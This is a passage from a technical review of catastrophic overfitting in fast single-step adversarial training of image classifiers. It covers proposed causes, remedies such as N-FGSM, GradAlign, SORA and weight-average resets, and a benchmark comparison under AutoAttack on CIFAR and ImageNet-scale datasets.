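When robustness is measured once per epoch, the collapse looks instantaneous. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Pan repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches to see how the collapse unfolds within an epoch. Most of the change happened between two consecutive saves.

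| Measurement | Last healthy save | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 would mean that both attacks change the image in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are perpendicular. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Clean accuracy probably rises here because FGSM no longer produces harmful images, so the network is in effect training on ordinary ones. Accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86%, so testing with that attack did not reveal the collapse.

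Pan took measurements every 50 batches and found a short warning period, in which the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD-10 dropped. Of the validation images that the network had classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The network's score for the correct class on these images tended to be only slightly higher than its score for the runner-up. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48, so some images seem to be fragile regardless of the training run.

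Other experiments suggest that the collapse starts with a minority of images. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, found that before the collapse, instead of raising the loss on every training image, the attack lowers it on a few, as FGSM did in the worked example. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) sorted CIFAR-10 images by the size of their gradients and trained on each group separately. As the step size grew, the groups with the largest gradients collapsed first.

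The final changes that a multi-step attack makes to images also shrink during the collapse. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) used this to detect the collapse with a two-step attack. The attack fooled the network on only 16% of images, which alone would have suggested that the network was robust.

A random start doesn't always prevent the collapse, even in runs that end with a robust model. Li and colleagues measured robustness every ten batches in one apparently healthy run. It dropped suddenly and recovered within a few batches, too quickly for once-per-epoch measurements to show. They suggest that the random start sometimes lets FGSM find a harmful direction again, and that this becomes less likely late in training.

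### Robust overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is easily confused with robust overfitting, a slower problem that also affects multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps reducing the loss on attacked training images but increases it on attacked test images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, which limited the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, using the network saved at an earlier point in training cut the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%.

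Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, in which a model resists an attack better on training images than on test images. In catastrophic overfitting, the model resists a weak attack but not a strong one, even on the training images. A developer can therefore detect it by running PGD on a single training batch. That check would not reveal robust overfitting. Testing with FGSM on held-out images could, but it would miss catastrophic overfitting.

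Preventing catastrophic collapse does not prevent smaller losses of robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that prevented the collapse in training runs of up to 200 epochs, but robustness on test images still declined slightly after 30 epochs.

One of Pan's runs, which used a more elaborate single-step method, is harder to classify. The network's accuracy on validation images stayed at 59.2% under PGD-10, but its accuracy on test images was 25.6% under PGD-50 and below 8% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation data, which is puzzling because the training set did not include those images.

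### Variety, length and straightness

Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the attacks. When FGSM starts from the clean image, it changes nearly every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, so the network never trains on smaller changes and may become robust only to changes of that size. A random start also produces changes between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

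Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether the pixel changes need to vary in size by running PGD-10 and then pushing every change out to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ before training on the image. The changes were then as uniform in size as those of FGSM, but the network kept 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% after FGSM training. Training therefore worked without variety in the size of the changes, but it did require an attack that searched for a harmful combination of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$.

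They proposed that a random start helps by making the overall change shorter. If the start is uniform over the allowed range and the step has size $\alpha$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon=8/255$, a step of 8/255 gives a perturbation length of about 6.5/255, and a step of 10/255 gives about 7.1/255. A step of 16/255 gives 8/255, the same length as FGSM from the clean image. This matches Wong and colleagues' results, in which training collapsed only with the two full-length attacks.

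A shorter change helps because the error in FGSM's straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance. Randomness seems to matter little. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped training before any collapse, FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35%, close to the random-start version's 45.60%.

Length can't be the only cause. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) took random-start changes made with a step of up to 6/255 and stretched them to the full length of an FGSM change. Robustness did not collapse when they trained on the stretched changes at $\varepsilon=8/255$, so the direction of the change matters too. The stretched changes pointed more towards the random start and less along the gradient than FGSM changes do.

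A result on ImageNet also fits the length explanation poorly. At 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed after three epochs, while FGSM from the clean image, which makes longer changes, did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the experiment with other random seeds because training on ImageNet takes so much computation.

Their broader explanation is that the loss stops being approximately straight within the allowed range. They measured how straight it is by comparing $g(x)$, the gradient of the loss at the clean image, with $g(x+\eta)$, the gradient at a random nearby point:

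$$\text{gradient alignment}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(g(x),\ g(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so FGSM had been solving the inner maximisation almost as well as PGD. An untrained network of the same design has an alignment of about 0.85, which helps to explain why FGSM training works at first.

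The collapse also occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. A tiny random change to the image then switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

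They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deeper networks. Pan's measurements suggest that the damage there is spread out. Restoring the most-changed fifth of the weight arrays to their earlier values raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network.

If misaligned gradients cause the collapse, keeping them aligned should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for misalignment and saw no collapse, even at 32/255. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that all three runs with the penalty collapsed at 16/255. In any case, misalignment explains how FGSM fails, but not why training leads to weights that make it fail.

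### Vulnerable to small changes, robust to large ones

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) describes a more specific change in the loss. FGSM training updates the network only on the image a full step away, so it doesn't penalize errors on the images in between. A collapsed network may correctly classify a clean image of a dog and the same image after the full FGSM step, but misclassify it after a fraction of that step.

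They call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they took the images that the network classified correctly both when clean and after the full step, and tested 100 points along the way. The measure is the share of these images that the network misclassifies at one or more of those points:

$$f_\theta\big(x+k\,\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L})\big)\neq y\quad\text{for some } 0<k<1$$

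In a long run with a random start, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD-7 fell sharply. Distortion disappeared around epoch 45 and robustness returned. Distortion reappeared around epoch 72, and the network never recovered. With two multi-step methods, distortion stayed at zero throughout training and robustness did not collapse.

This close match could mean that distortion causes the collapse, or that the two have a common cause. To find the order of events, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured an FGSM run batch by batch, beginning shortly before its collapse. Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero, and steps of every length in the FGSM direction became about equally harmless. Short FGSM steps became more harmful than long ones only after batch 392, with the greatest effect at about 20% of full length.

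In that run, distortion appeared after robustness was lost, so it can't have caused the loss. Kim and colleagues measured only once per epoch, so they could not have detected a delay of a few hundred batches. Their run also used a random start, which Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's did not, so the order of events could differ between the two methods.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found a collapse without distortion. They trained a network against one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates how far an input must move to reach the nearest wrong answer, then moves it slightly farther. Between about epochs 36 and 65, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero, but longer changes to the input remained more harmful than shorter ones throughout. The attack failed because its changes had become too short. So distortion is only one way a single-step attack can fail, though it probably helps keep an FGSM-trained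 network from recovering.

### What the network gains by collapsing

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge et al., 2022) proposes that training favours the collapse because it gives the network a shortcut to high accuracy under FGSM. Some image features are easy to learn and predict the label well, but an attacker can easily erase them. Others are harder to learn but survive an attack. A working training attack makes the easy features unreliable, so the network has to learn the hard ones. If the network instead distorts its gradients so that FGSM stops erasing the easy features, it can use them again.

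They tested this by planting an easy feature in CIFAR-10. To every image $x$ with label $y$, they added a faint pattern $v(y)$ specific to its class, with strength $\beta$:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

Each pixel of the pattern is +1 or −1, scaled by $\beta$, so an attacker with $\varepsilon\ge\beta$ can remove the pattern completely. They then trained with FGSM at $\varepsilon$ = 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images does not collapse. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the network did not use the pattern and robustness stayed about the same. When $\beta$ was much larger, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification. When $\beta$ was close to $\varepsilon$, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

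In one run with $\beta=8/255$ and $\varepsilon=6/255$, they tracked which features the network used by also testing it on images with no pattern or with another class's pattern. Before robustness collapsed at around epoch 8, the network used both the pattern and the original image. Afterwards it relied on the pattern alone, as a network does after ordinary training on the same data. A PGD-trained network kept using both and stayed robust.

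This is strong evidence that features in the data can trigger a collapse, because the data was what they changed. They got the same result with other datasets, a larger network and a different limit on the attacker. It doesn't prove that natural images cause collapses in the same way, since nobody can list the easy features in an ordinary photograph. But it does explain why, with the same network and attack, robustness can collapse on one dataset and not on another, which the straightness of the loss alone does not explain.

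Zhao and colleagues argue that the shortcut comes from the attack itself. In their account, FGSM's changes come to contain a weak trigger for each class, and the network learns to predict the label from it. The term comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone alters training data so that a model learns to give a chosen answer whenever a pattern, the trigger, is present. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet.

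To test the idea, the researchers kept a running average of the FGSM changes for each class and added a penalty when new changes resembled that average. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, accuracy under PGD-50 ended at 0.00% without the penalty and 21.00% with it. Another penalty, on weights far from the average size in their layer, also prevented the collapse. The same penalty helped a network ignore class-specific patterns planted in its training images. With patterns of strength 6/255, it raised accuracy on clean images from 10.05% to 86.48%. With patterns of strength 8/255, accuracy with the penalty reached only 46.57%.

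Ortiz-Jimenez and Zhao both explain the collapse by saying that the network finds an easier way to get the right label, but they differ on whether the label comes from the image or the attack. The first explanation only requires FGSM to become harmless, while the second implies that FGSM images should be easier to classify than images with random noise of similar size. Zhao and colleagues' test results don't show this. Their collapsed network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, correctly classified 39.40% of clean images, 47.41% of FGSM images and 52.36% of images with only the initial random noise. The improvement from clean to FGSM images looks as if the attack is leaking the label, but noise alone could explain it. On CIFAR-10, FGSM images were harder to classify than both clean and noisy ones.

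The evidence for triggers is better on training images, where Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy under FGSM was at least as high as on noisy images. But their measurements of the attacks are evidence against triggers. If each class had a strong trigger, the FGSM changes for different classes should stay separate. They were clearly separate in a network that had not collapsed, but overlapped almost completely after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of the change. A more direct test would be to add one class's average FGSM change to images of another class, because a real trigger should make the network more likely to choose the first class.

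### Does the collapse lower the training loss?

Pan argues that the training loss hardly changes during the collapse, whereas it would be expected to fall if the model were learning a shortcut. In Pan's view, the weights drift into the vulnerable region because nothing in training prevents it.

Pan's evidence comes from comparing the network's current weights $w$ with a running average of its past weights, $\bar{w}$. Each batch moves the average only 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so it changes slowly. While the current weights collapsed, the average kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then measured networks along the straight line between the two:

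$$w(t)=\bar{w}+t\,(w-\bar{w}),\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Pan tested networks along the line from the robust average weights ($t=0$) to the current weights ($t=1$), recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The test covered six pairs of weights saved before the collapse and six saved after it. On the lines that ended in collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while accuracy under PGD-10 lost 69–77% of its value. The sharp drop in accuracy came 60–80% of the way along.

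Training moves the weights in a given direction in proportion to the slope of the loss in that direction. If the slope towards the collapse is close to zero, training does little to push the weights towards it or bring them back, and random variation between batches can move them into it.

The flat loss is hard to reconcile with the jump in accuracy under FGSM. This accuracy doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw a sudden rise on the training images as well. If the network gets twice as many attacked images right, its loss on them should normally fall.

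Two details of Pan's experiment may explain the difference. The line starts at the averaged weights instead of the last healthy ones, and averaged weights often have a lower loss, which could hide a fall caused by the collapse. Pan also trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which rewards the network for spreading some probability over the wrong classes. With ten classes, the loss then can't go below about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.30. A large gain in accuracy can therefore look like a modest percentage change in the loss.

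Pan's own results also suggest that random drift is not enough to explain the collapse in ordinary FGSM training. There, the weights drift in a persistent direction and eventually pull their average with them, so resetting them to that average does not reliably save the run. Random variation would tend to cancel out in the average, so something must be pushing the weights one way, and a shortcut that lowers the FGSM loss would do this. Unbiased drift is more plausible in Pan's more elaborate single-step method, whose added penalties suppress the persistent drift.

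The shortcut and the drift can both be part of the same collapse. The easy features create an incentive to make FGSM fail, and Pan's lines show that no barrier of high loss separates the robust weights from the vulnerable ones. As the weights cross, the gradients stop aligning and FGSM becomes harmless, so training against it no longer pushes the weights back toward robustness. Li and colleagues showed that a better attack can restore that push. They trained with FGSM from the clean image and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness dropped. The network collapsed several times and recovered each time.

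## Can single-step training be repaired, and how close does it come to multi-step training?

Switching to PGD whenever robustness drops, as Li and colleagues did, requires repeated robustness tests and extra gradient passes. Other remedies keep the single step. Some change it so that the attack stays effective, some penalise curvature in the loss, and one reverses the collapse by restoring averaged weights. On small networks at $\varepsilon=8/255$, the best of them now match multi-step training. There is much less evidence for larger perturbations, other kinds of image and larger datasets.

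### Changing the step

Wong and colleagues' random-start method moves the image to a random point, takes the gradient step and then clips the total change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. *Make Some Noise* (2022) points out that with large noise, the clipping can remove much of the gradient step. Its method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as data augmentation (an ordinary random alteration of the training images). The noisy image becomes the centre of the attack, and the method does not clip the result back to the $\varepsilon$ limit:

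$$x'=x+\eta,\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=x'+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),y)\big)$$

N-FGSM needs no extra gradient passes. It adds noise of up to $2\varepsilon$ and then takes a step of $\varepsilon$, so a pixel can move by as much as $3\varepsilon$. If the noise and the step are independent, the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{4\varepsilon^2/3+\varepsilon^2}\approx1.53\varepsilon$, or about 12/255 for $\varepsilon=8/255$. FGSM from the clean image changes pixels by only 8/255, yet it collapses where N-FGSM usually doesn't. This is further evidence that the size of the change isn't the only cause of the collapse.

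Teymourian and colleagues adjust the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. Their method, SORA, compares the slope at the two ends of a step. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start, $p=\mathrm{sign}(g)$ the direction of the step and $g'$ the gradient at the end. Along $p$, the slope is $\|g\|_1$ (the sum of the absolute values in $g$) at the start and $p^{T}g'$ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, after a step of

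$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-p^{T}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the length of the step just taken, but SORA uses a fixed 0.02 (about 5/255) in its place. If the slope has not changed, the formula sets no limit and SORA uses its maximum of $2\varepsilon$. If the slope has reversed, the next step is shorter than $\alpha_0$.

In the example with the curve $\ell(d)$, FGSM steps from 0 to −1. The slope in the direction of travel is 0.1 at the start and −2.6 at the end, so the ratio is −26 and the formula shortens the step from 1 to 1/27. The shortened step raises the loss slightly, to about 1.004, whereas the full step cuts it to 0.2. The loss is still far below its maximum of 1.8, which is on the other side of 0.

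SORA gets $g'$ with little extra computation by continuing the weight update's backward pass to the pixels of the attacked image. It smooths the estimate over many batches, applies it to the next batch and draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and $\alpha^*$. On CIFAR-10 it chose the maximum step almost throughout, but on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, it kept adjusting the step. Accuracy on PathMNIST under PGD-10 was 45.56% with the full method and 17.23% without the adaptive step length. The two gradients also gave an early warning in one FGSM run, where the cosine between them began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

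Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, change the shape of the step. FGSM moves every pixel equally, including those whose gradient is so close to zero that a little noise would flip its sign. Their $l^p$ method moves such pixels less:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot\left|\frac{g}{\|g\|_q}\right|^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

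The power applies to each pixel separately. With $q=1$ (infinite $p$), the formula gives FGSM. With $q=2$, each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient. No fixed $p$ worked well everywhere. On CIFAR-10, training with $p$ of 32 or more eventually collapsed, while training with $p$ of 2 or 4 was stable but reached only 20–40% accuracy under PGD-50.

The method therefore chooses $p$ separately for each image, using a measure of how many pixels share the gradient:

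$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

This number is 1 if the gradient is concentrated in a single pixel value, and equals the number of pixel values if the gradient is spread evenly across them. It fell sharply when training collapsed. When it is low, the method lowers $p$, which brings the step closer to the gradient's direction. The computation adds about 2% to training time.

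Some of the benefit may come from a shorter step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with $p=32$ the root-mean-square change is at most $3072^{-1/32}\varepsilon$, or 6.2/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found that shortening FGSM's step to 7/255 helped.

### Penalising a bent loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, targets the misaligned gradients directly. It adds a term to the training loss, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows as gradient alignment falls:

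$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-\text{gradient alignment}\big)$$

Reducing this term requires differentiating a gradient in the weight update, which made training about three times slower than with FGSM. In Pan and Yao's FastAT benchmark, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 6,954 for multi-step PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign was slower than PGD, taking 35,944 seconds compared with 28,575.

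Comparing outputs takes less computation than comparing gradients. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) penalises differences between the network's outputs on FGSM images and on three-step PGD images. The method builds the PGD version for only one image per batch, so it adds little computation. The paper reports 46% accuracy under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10 after 30 minutes of training. Pan's later measurements point to a weakness in this penalty. Pan's collapsed network kept 86% accuracy under a three-step attack, so its outputs on the two kinds of image might have differed very little.

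Most recent methods instead link the outputs on an attacked image to those at the attack's starting point or on the clean image. Pan's version uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(z_c,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+m\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

where $z_c$ and $z_a$ are the scores that the network gives each class on the clean and attacked image, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ collect the scores for a batch of $B$ images. The first term trains the network to label clean images correctly. The other two pull its attacked outputs towards its clean ones, for each image separately and for the whole batch together. The batch term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, an idea from an earlier method called NuAT. LIET, another leading method, penalises differences between predicted probabilities and also tries to remove information about the label from the attack, which recalls the label leaking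 that Kurakin and colleagues found.

Linking outputs doesn't rule out masking, because a collapsed network also gives similar outputs at both ends of a harmless step. In four CIFAR-10 runs without other protection, Pan's version collapsed twice. Pan argues that the penalty should start from the clean image, since starting from the attack's random point rewards the network for flattening the direction the attack uses. The evidence is mixed. One of Pan's runs with the random starting point reached 49.85% under AutoAttack. Mehouachi and Jabari also used a random starting point, and none of their runs with the $l^p$ step and an output penalty collapsed.

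### Restoring averaged weights

Pan lets the collapse begin and then undoes it. The running average of the weights, $\bar w$, which outlasted the collapse in Pan's FGSM run, serves as a backup for the current weights $w$. After each epoch $t$, Pan measures the current network's PGD-10 accuracy $p_t$ on held-out images and applies a rule:

$$w\leftarrow\bar w\quad\text{if}\quad \max_{s\le t}p_s-p_t>8\text{ points}$$

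The rule allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. The benchmark already runs this PGD-10 test to choose the final model, so the resets need no extra gradient passes.

Pan chose 8 points because healthy and collapsing runs were clearly separated. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of 8 detected the collapse at once, and the final network had 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the averaged weights had also begun to deteriorate, and accuracy ended at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without any detection, gave 49.99%, so the recovery came from the averaged weights.

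Gentler and more frequent corrections were less reliable. Every few batches, Pan tried pulling the weights towards their average if the two networks' predictions had diverged. One of five runs still failed, because its predictions changed too slowly to trigger the correction. A stronger pull ruined training altogether. Resets also can't rescue plain FGSM training, where the average itself drifts. Accuracy was 38.34% with resets, and the benchmark reports 37.28% without them.

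None of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs with the reset rule collapsed, but this is limited evidence for the rule because it acted in only one of them (three times according to the text, four according to the results table). Two runs without the rule collapsed, including the one that kept 59.2% accuracy on validation images while failing on test images, which the rule could not have detected. That run's seed (the number that fixes its random choices) survived with the rule enabled, even though no reset occurred. Pan notes that merely adding measurements to a run can change which seeds collapse. The evidence for resets is therefore mainly the one rescued run and the experiments that varied the rule's threshold and timing.

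### The comparison under AutoAttack

Researchers had tested these remedies with different networks, training schedules and attacks. Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and trained each with three seeds, using the same small networks (ResNet-18 or a close variant), 100 epochs and no extra data. Pan later used the same protocol for the reset method, with four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny-ImageNet. Mehouachi and Jabari also ran their method in the benchmark, alone and with a noisy start and an output penalty.

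The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=8/255$, with the standard deviation across seeds. Training time is for CIFAR-10, relative to FGSM training that starts from the clean image.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 3.5 |
| Output penalties with resets | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 | about 1.9 |
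| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 1.5 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 1.3 |
| $l^p$ with noisy start and output penalty | 49.62 ± 0.18 | 26.40 ± 0.11 | – | 1.4 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 2.8 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 1.0 |
| $l^p$ alone | 46.77 ± 0.14 | 24.27 ± 0.57 | – | 1.0 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 3.5 |
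| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 1.0 |
| FGSM from the clean image | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 1.0 |
| ELLE, a penalty for a curved loss | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 1.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the reset method matches the best multi-step result in about half the time. LIET comes within half a point of that result in 37% of the time. N-FGSM is 2.7 points behind but trains as quickly as plain FGSM. A developer with a tight budget can therefore get the first large gain with no extra compute, but the last two or three points take 30–90% more.

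The single-step advantage over PGD on CIFAR-10 disappears when both use weight averaging. Several fast methods beat PGD without averaging by five points or more, but averaging alone adds 6.2 points to PGD. Pan and Yao say that they gave every method averaging, yet they list PGD with and without it as separate entries, so the fast methods should be compared with the averaged PGD entry.

The choice of attack also affects the ranking. On CIFAR-10, LIET scores 55.97% under PGD-50 and averaged PGD training scores 54.17%, but AutoAttack reverses their order. Switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 6.0 points for LIET, 3.7 for PGD training, and 13 for SSAT, an older single-step method. Even without a collapse, some single-step training leaves more weaknesses that PGD misses than PGD training does.

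On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the reset method scores higher than multi-step training, but none of the runs in the table used a reset on those datasets, so the scores come from the output penalties alone. They also depend heavily on tuning. With the batch penalty at its CIFAR-10 strength, accuracy was 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan tried about ten combinations of the two penalty strengths on CIFAR-100 before reaching 27.15%. The 0.25-point lead over PGD is much smaller than the effect of that tuning, and the PGD result comes from the benchmark's standard settings.

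### What the spreads reveal, and what they hide

A large standard deviation often means that some runs worked and others failed. ELLE's 32.46 ± 25.27 on CIFAR-10 fits two networks at about 47% and one at about 3%. Depending on the seed, this method would produce a fairly robust network or a nearly defenceless one, rather than one near the 32% average. Random-start FGSM's 43.09 ± 5.33 fits a milder split, with two networks near 46% and one near 37%.

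A small spread doesn't guarantee stable training, because the benchmark tests the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, rather than the one from the last epoch. If a run collapses at epoch 37, the reported accuracy can come from epoch 33. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it makes a complete failure look like a modest loss of accuracy.

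Mehouachi and Jabari saw this in a control experiment that combined an ordinary FGSM step with a noisy start and an output penalty. On one seed, validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, but the selected checkpoint still scored 39.21% under AutoAttack. The other two seeds averaged 49.34%. The published summary, 45.96 ± 5.85, looks much like the result for random-start FGSM. Their $l^p$ method, used alone, also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100, after the selected checkpoint, and its spread was only 0.57.

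The same selection explains how FGSM from the clean image can score 37.28%, even though Wong and colleagues' fully trained version scored zero. Averaging the weights also helps, because the average often collapses later than the current weights or not at all. Pan found 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's published training curves, and in seven of them the averaged weights never collapsed.

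Checkpoint selection can also pick a collapsed network. ELLE's accuracy under PGD-10 was 50.74 ± 3.46 over three runs, so none can have scored below about 46.7%. The network that AutoAttack almost completely broke must therefore have scored nearly as well as the others under PGD-10. One of Pan's collapsed checkpoints had 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 and 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its single-step and PGD attack directions was only 0.055, so multiplying the selection score by this cosine would have ruled it out. That check would have missed the run that failed only on test images, because its cosine was high, at 0.854.

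### How far does parity extend?

Three or four runs without a collapse can't show that a method is safe. If the true collapse rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no collapse in four independent runs is $(1-r)^4$. This stays above 5% until $r$ reaches 53%, so four clean runs are compatible with a method that fails about half the time. For three runs, the limit is 63%. A developer would need 59 clean runs to bring the limit on the collapse rate below 5%, which would cancel the compute savings. For a single expensive model, testing that model thoroughly is more practical than estimating how often the method fails.

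The robustness of the surviving networks seems real. Pan compared which of 500 images each network still classified correctly under AutoAttack. Largely the same images were hard across the sixteen healthy networks, with a mean rank correlation of 0.82. The strongest surviving network trained with Pan's output penalties scored 0.847 on the same measure, and a collapsed network scored 0.386. However, a ranking based on how hard the images were without any attack scored 0.79, so most of the correlation isn't specific to robustness.

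Larger perturbations are harder to defend against with single-step training. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD-50 for random-start FGSM training, even when they stopped it before the collapse. PGD-10 training reached 30.65%. A second attack step helps, but two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger radii. Adding GradAlign to it prevented the collapse at 16/255.

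Newer single-step methods are more robust at a radius of 16/255, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. In Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments with a larger network, the $l^p$ method had 37.16% accuracy under PGD-50 and N-FGSM had 25.11%, a lead of 12 points. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 25.89% and 22.50%, a lead of 3.4 points. Clean accuracies differ between the two tests, so the tests probably used different training runs, but the advantage is still much less certain than the PGD result suggests. Neither comparison includes a multi-step method, so they can't show that single-step training matches multi-step training at 16/255.

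A remedy tuned on one kind of image may fail on another. N-FGSM is among the more dependable methods in the FastAT benchmark, but Teymourian and colleagues measured only 1.90% accuracy for it on PathMNIST under AutoAttack at 8/255. SORA reached 35.54% there with the same settings as on every other dataset. The researchers also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss of robustness on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

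### Larger datasets and models

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so researchers rarely repeat runs, and the results conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that only the random-start version of FGSM collapsed at a perturbation size of 6/255. In the results Mehouachi and Jabari compare, FGSM from the clean image collapsed instead, falling to 0.08% accuracy under PGD-50, while random-start FGSM kept 16.49%. N-FGSM reached 17.12% and the $l^p$ method 19.79%. At 2/255, all four methods were within 1.4 points of each other, so the choice of method mattered little for small perturbations.

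Those networks started with weights from ordinary ImageNet training and were then adversarially fine-tuned for 15 epochs. This saves compute, but the results may not carry over to adversarial training from scratch. The comparison includes no multi-step method or AutoAttack results. Teymourian and colleagues did use AutoAttack at 8/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset. SORA kept 18.56% accuracy, N-FGSM kept 15.52%, and plain FGSM kept none.

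Memory can also limit a method that trains quickly. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradient information gathered earlier in training, scored 49.89% on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as LIET. On Tiny-ImageNet, it needed 18.57 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 4.61 for LIET and 4.56 for plain FGSM. N-FGSM also used 4.56 gigabytes and took less than a third of PGD's training time, so it is easier to scale, though less accurate.

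Developers can also vary the attack's strength during training. AdvXL, a scheme for adversarially training very large image models, follows a light pre-training phase with a short fine-tuning phase against a stronger attack. Li and colleagues saw networks quickly recover lost robustness, which suggests why this order could work. But their networks were small and had lost robustness only recently, so a large model that has trained for a long time against a failed attack may need far more repair.

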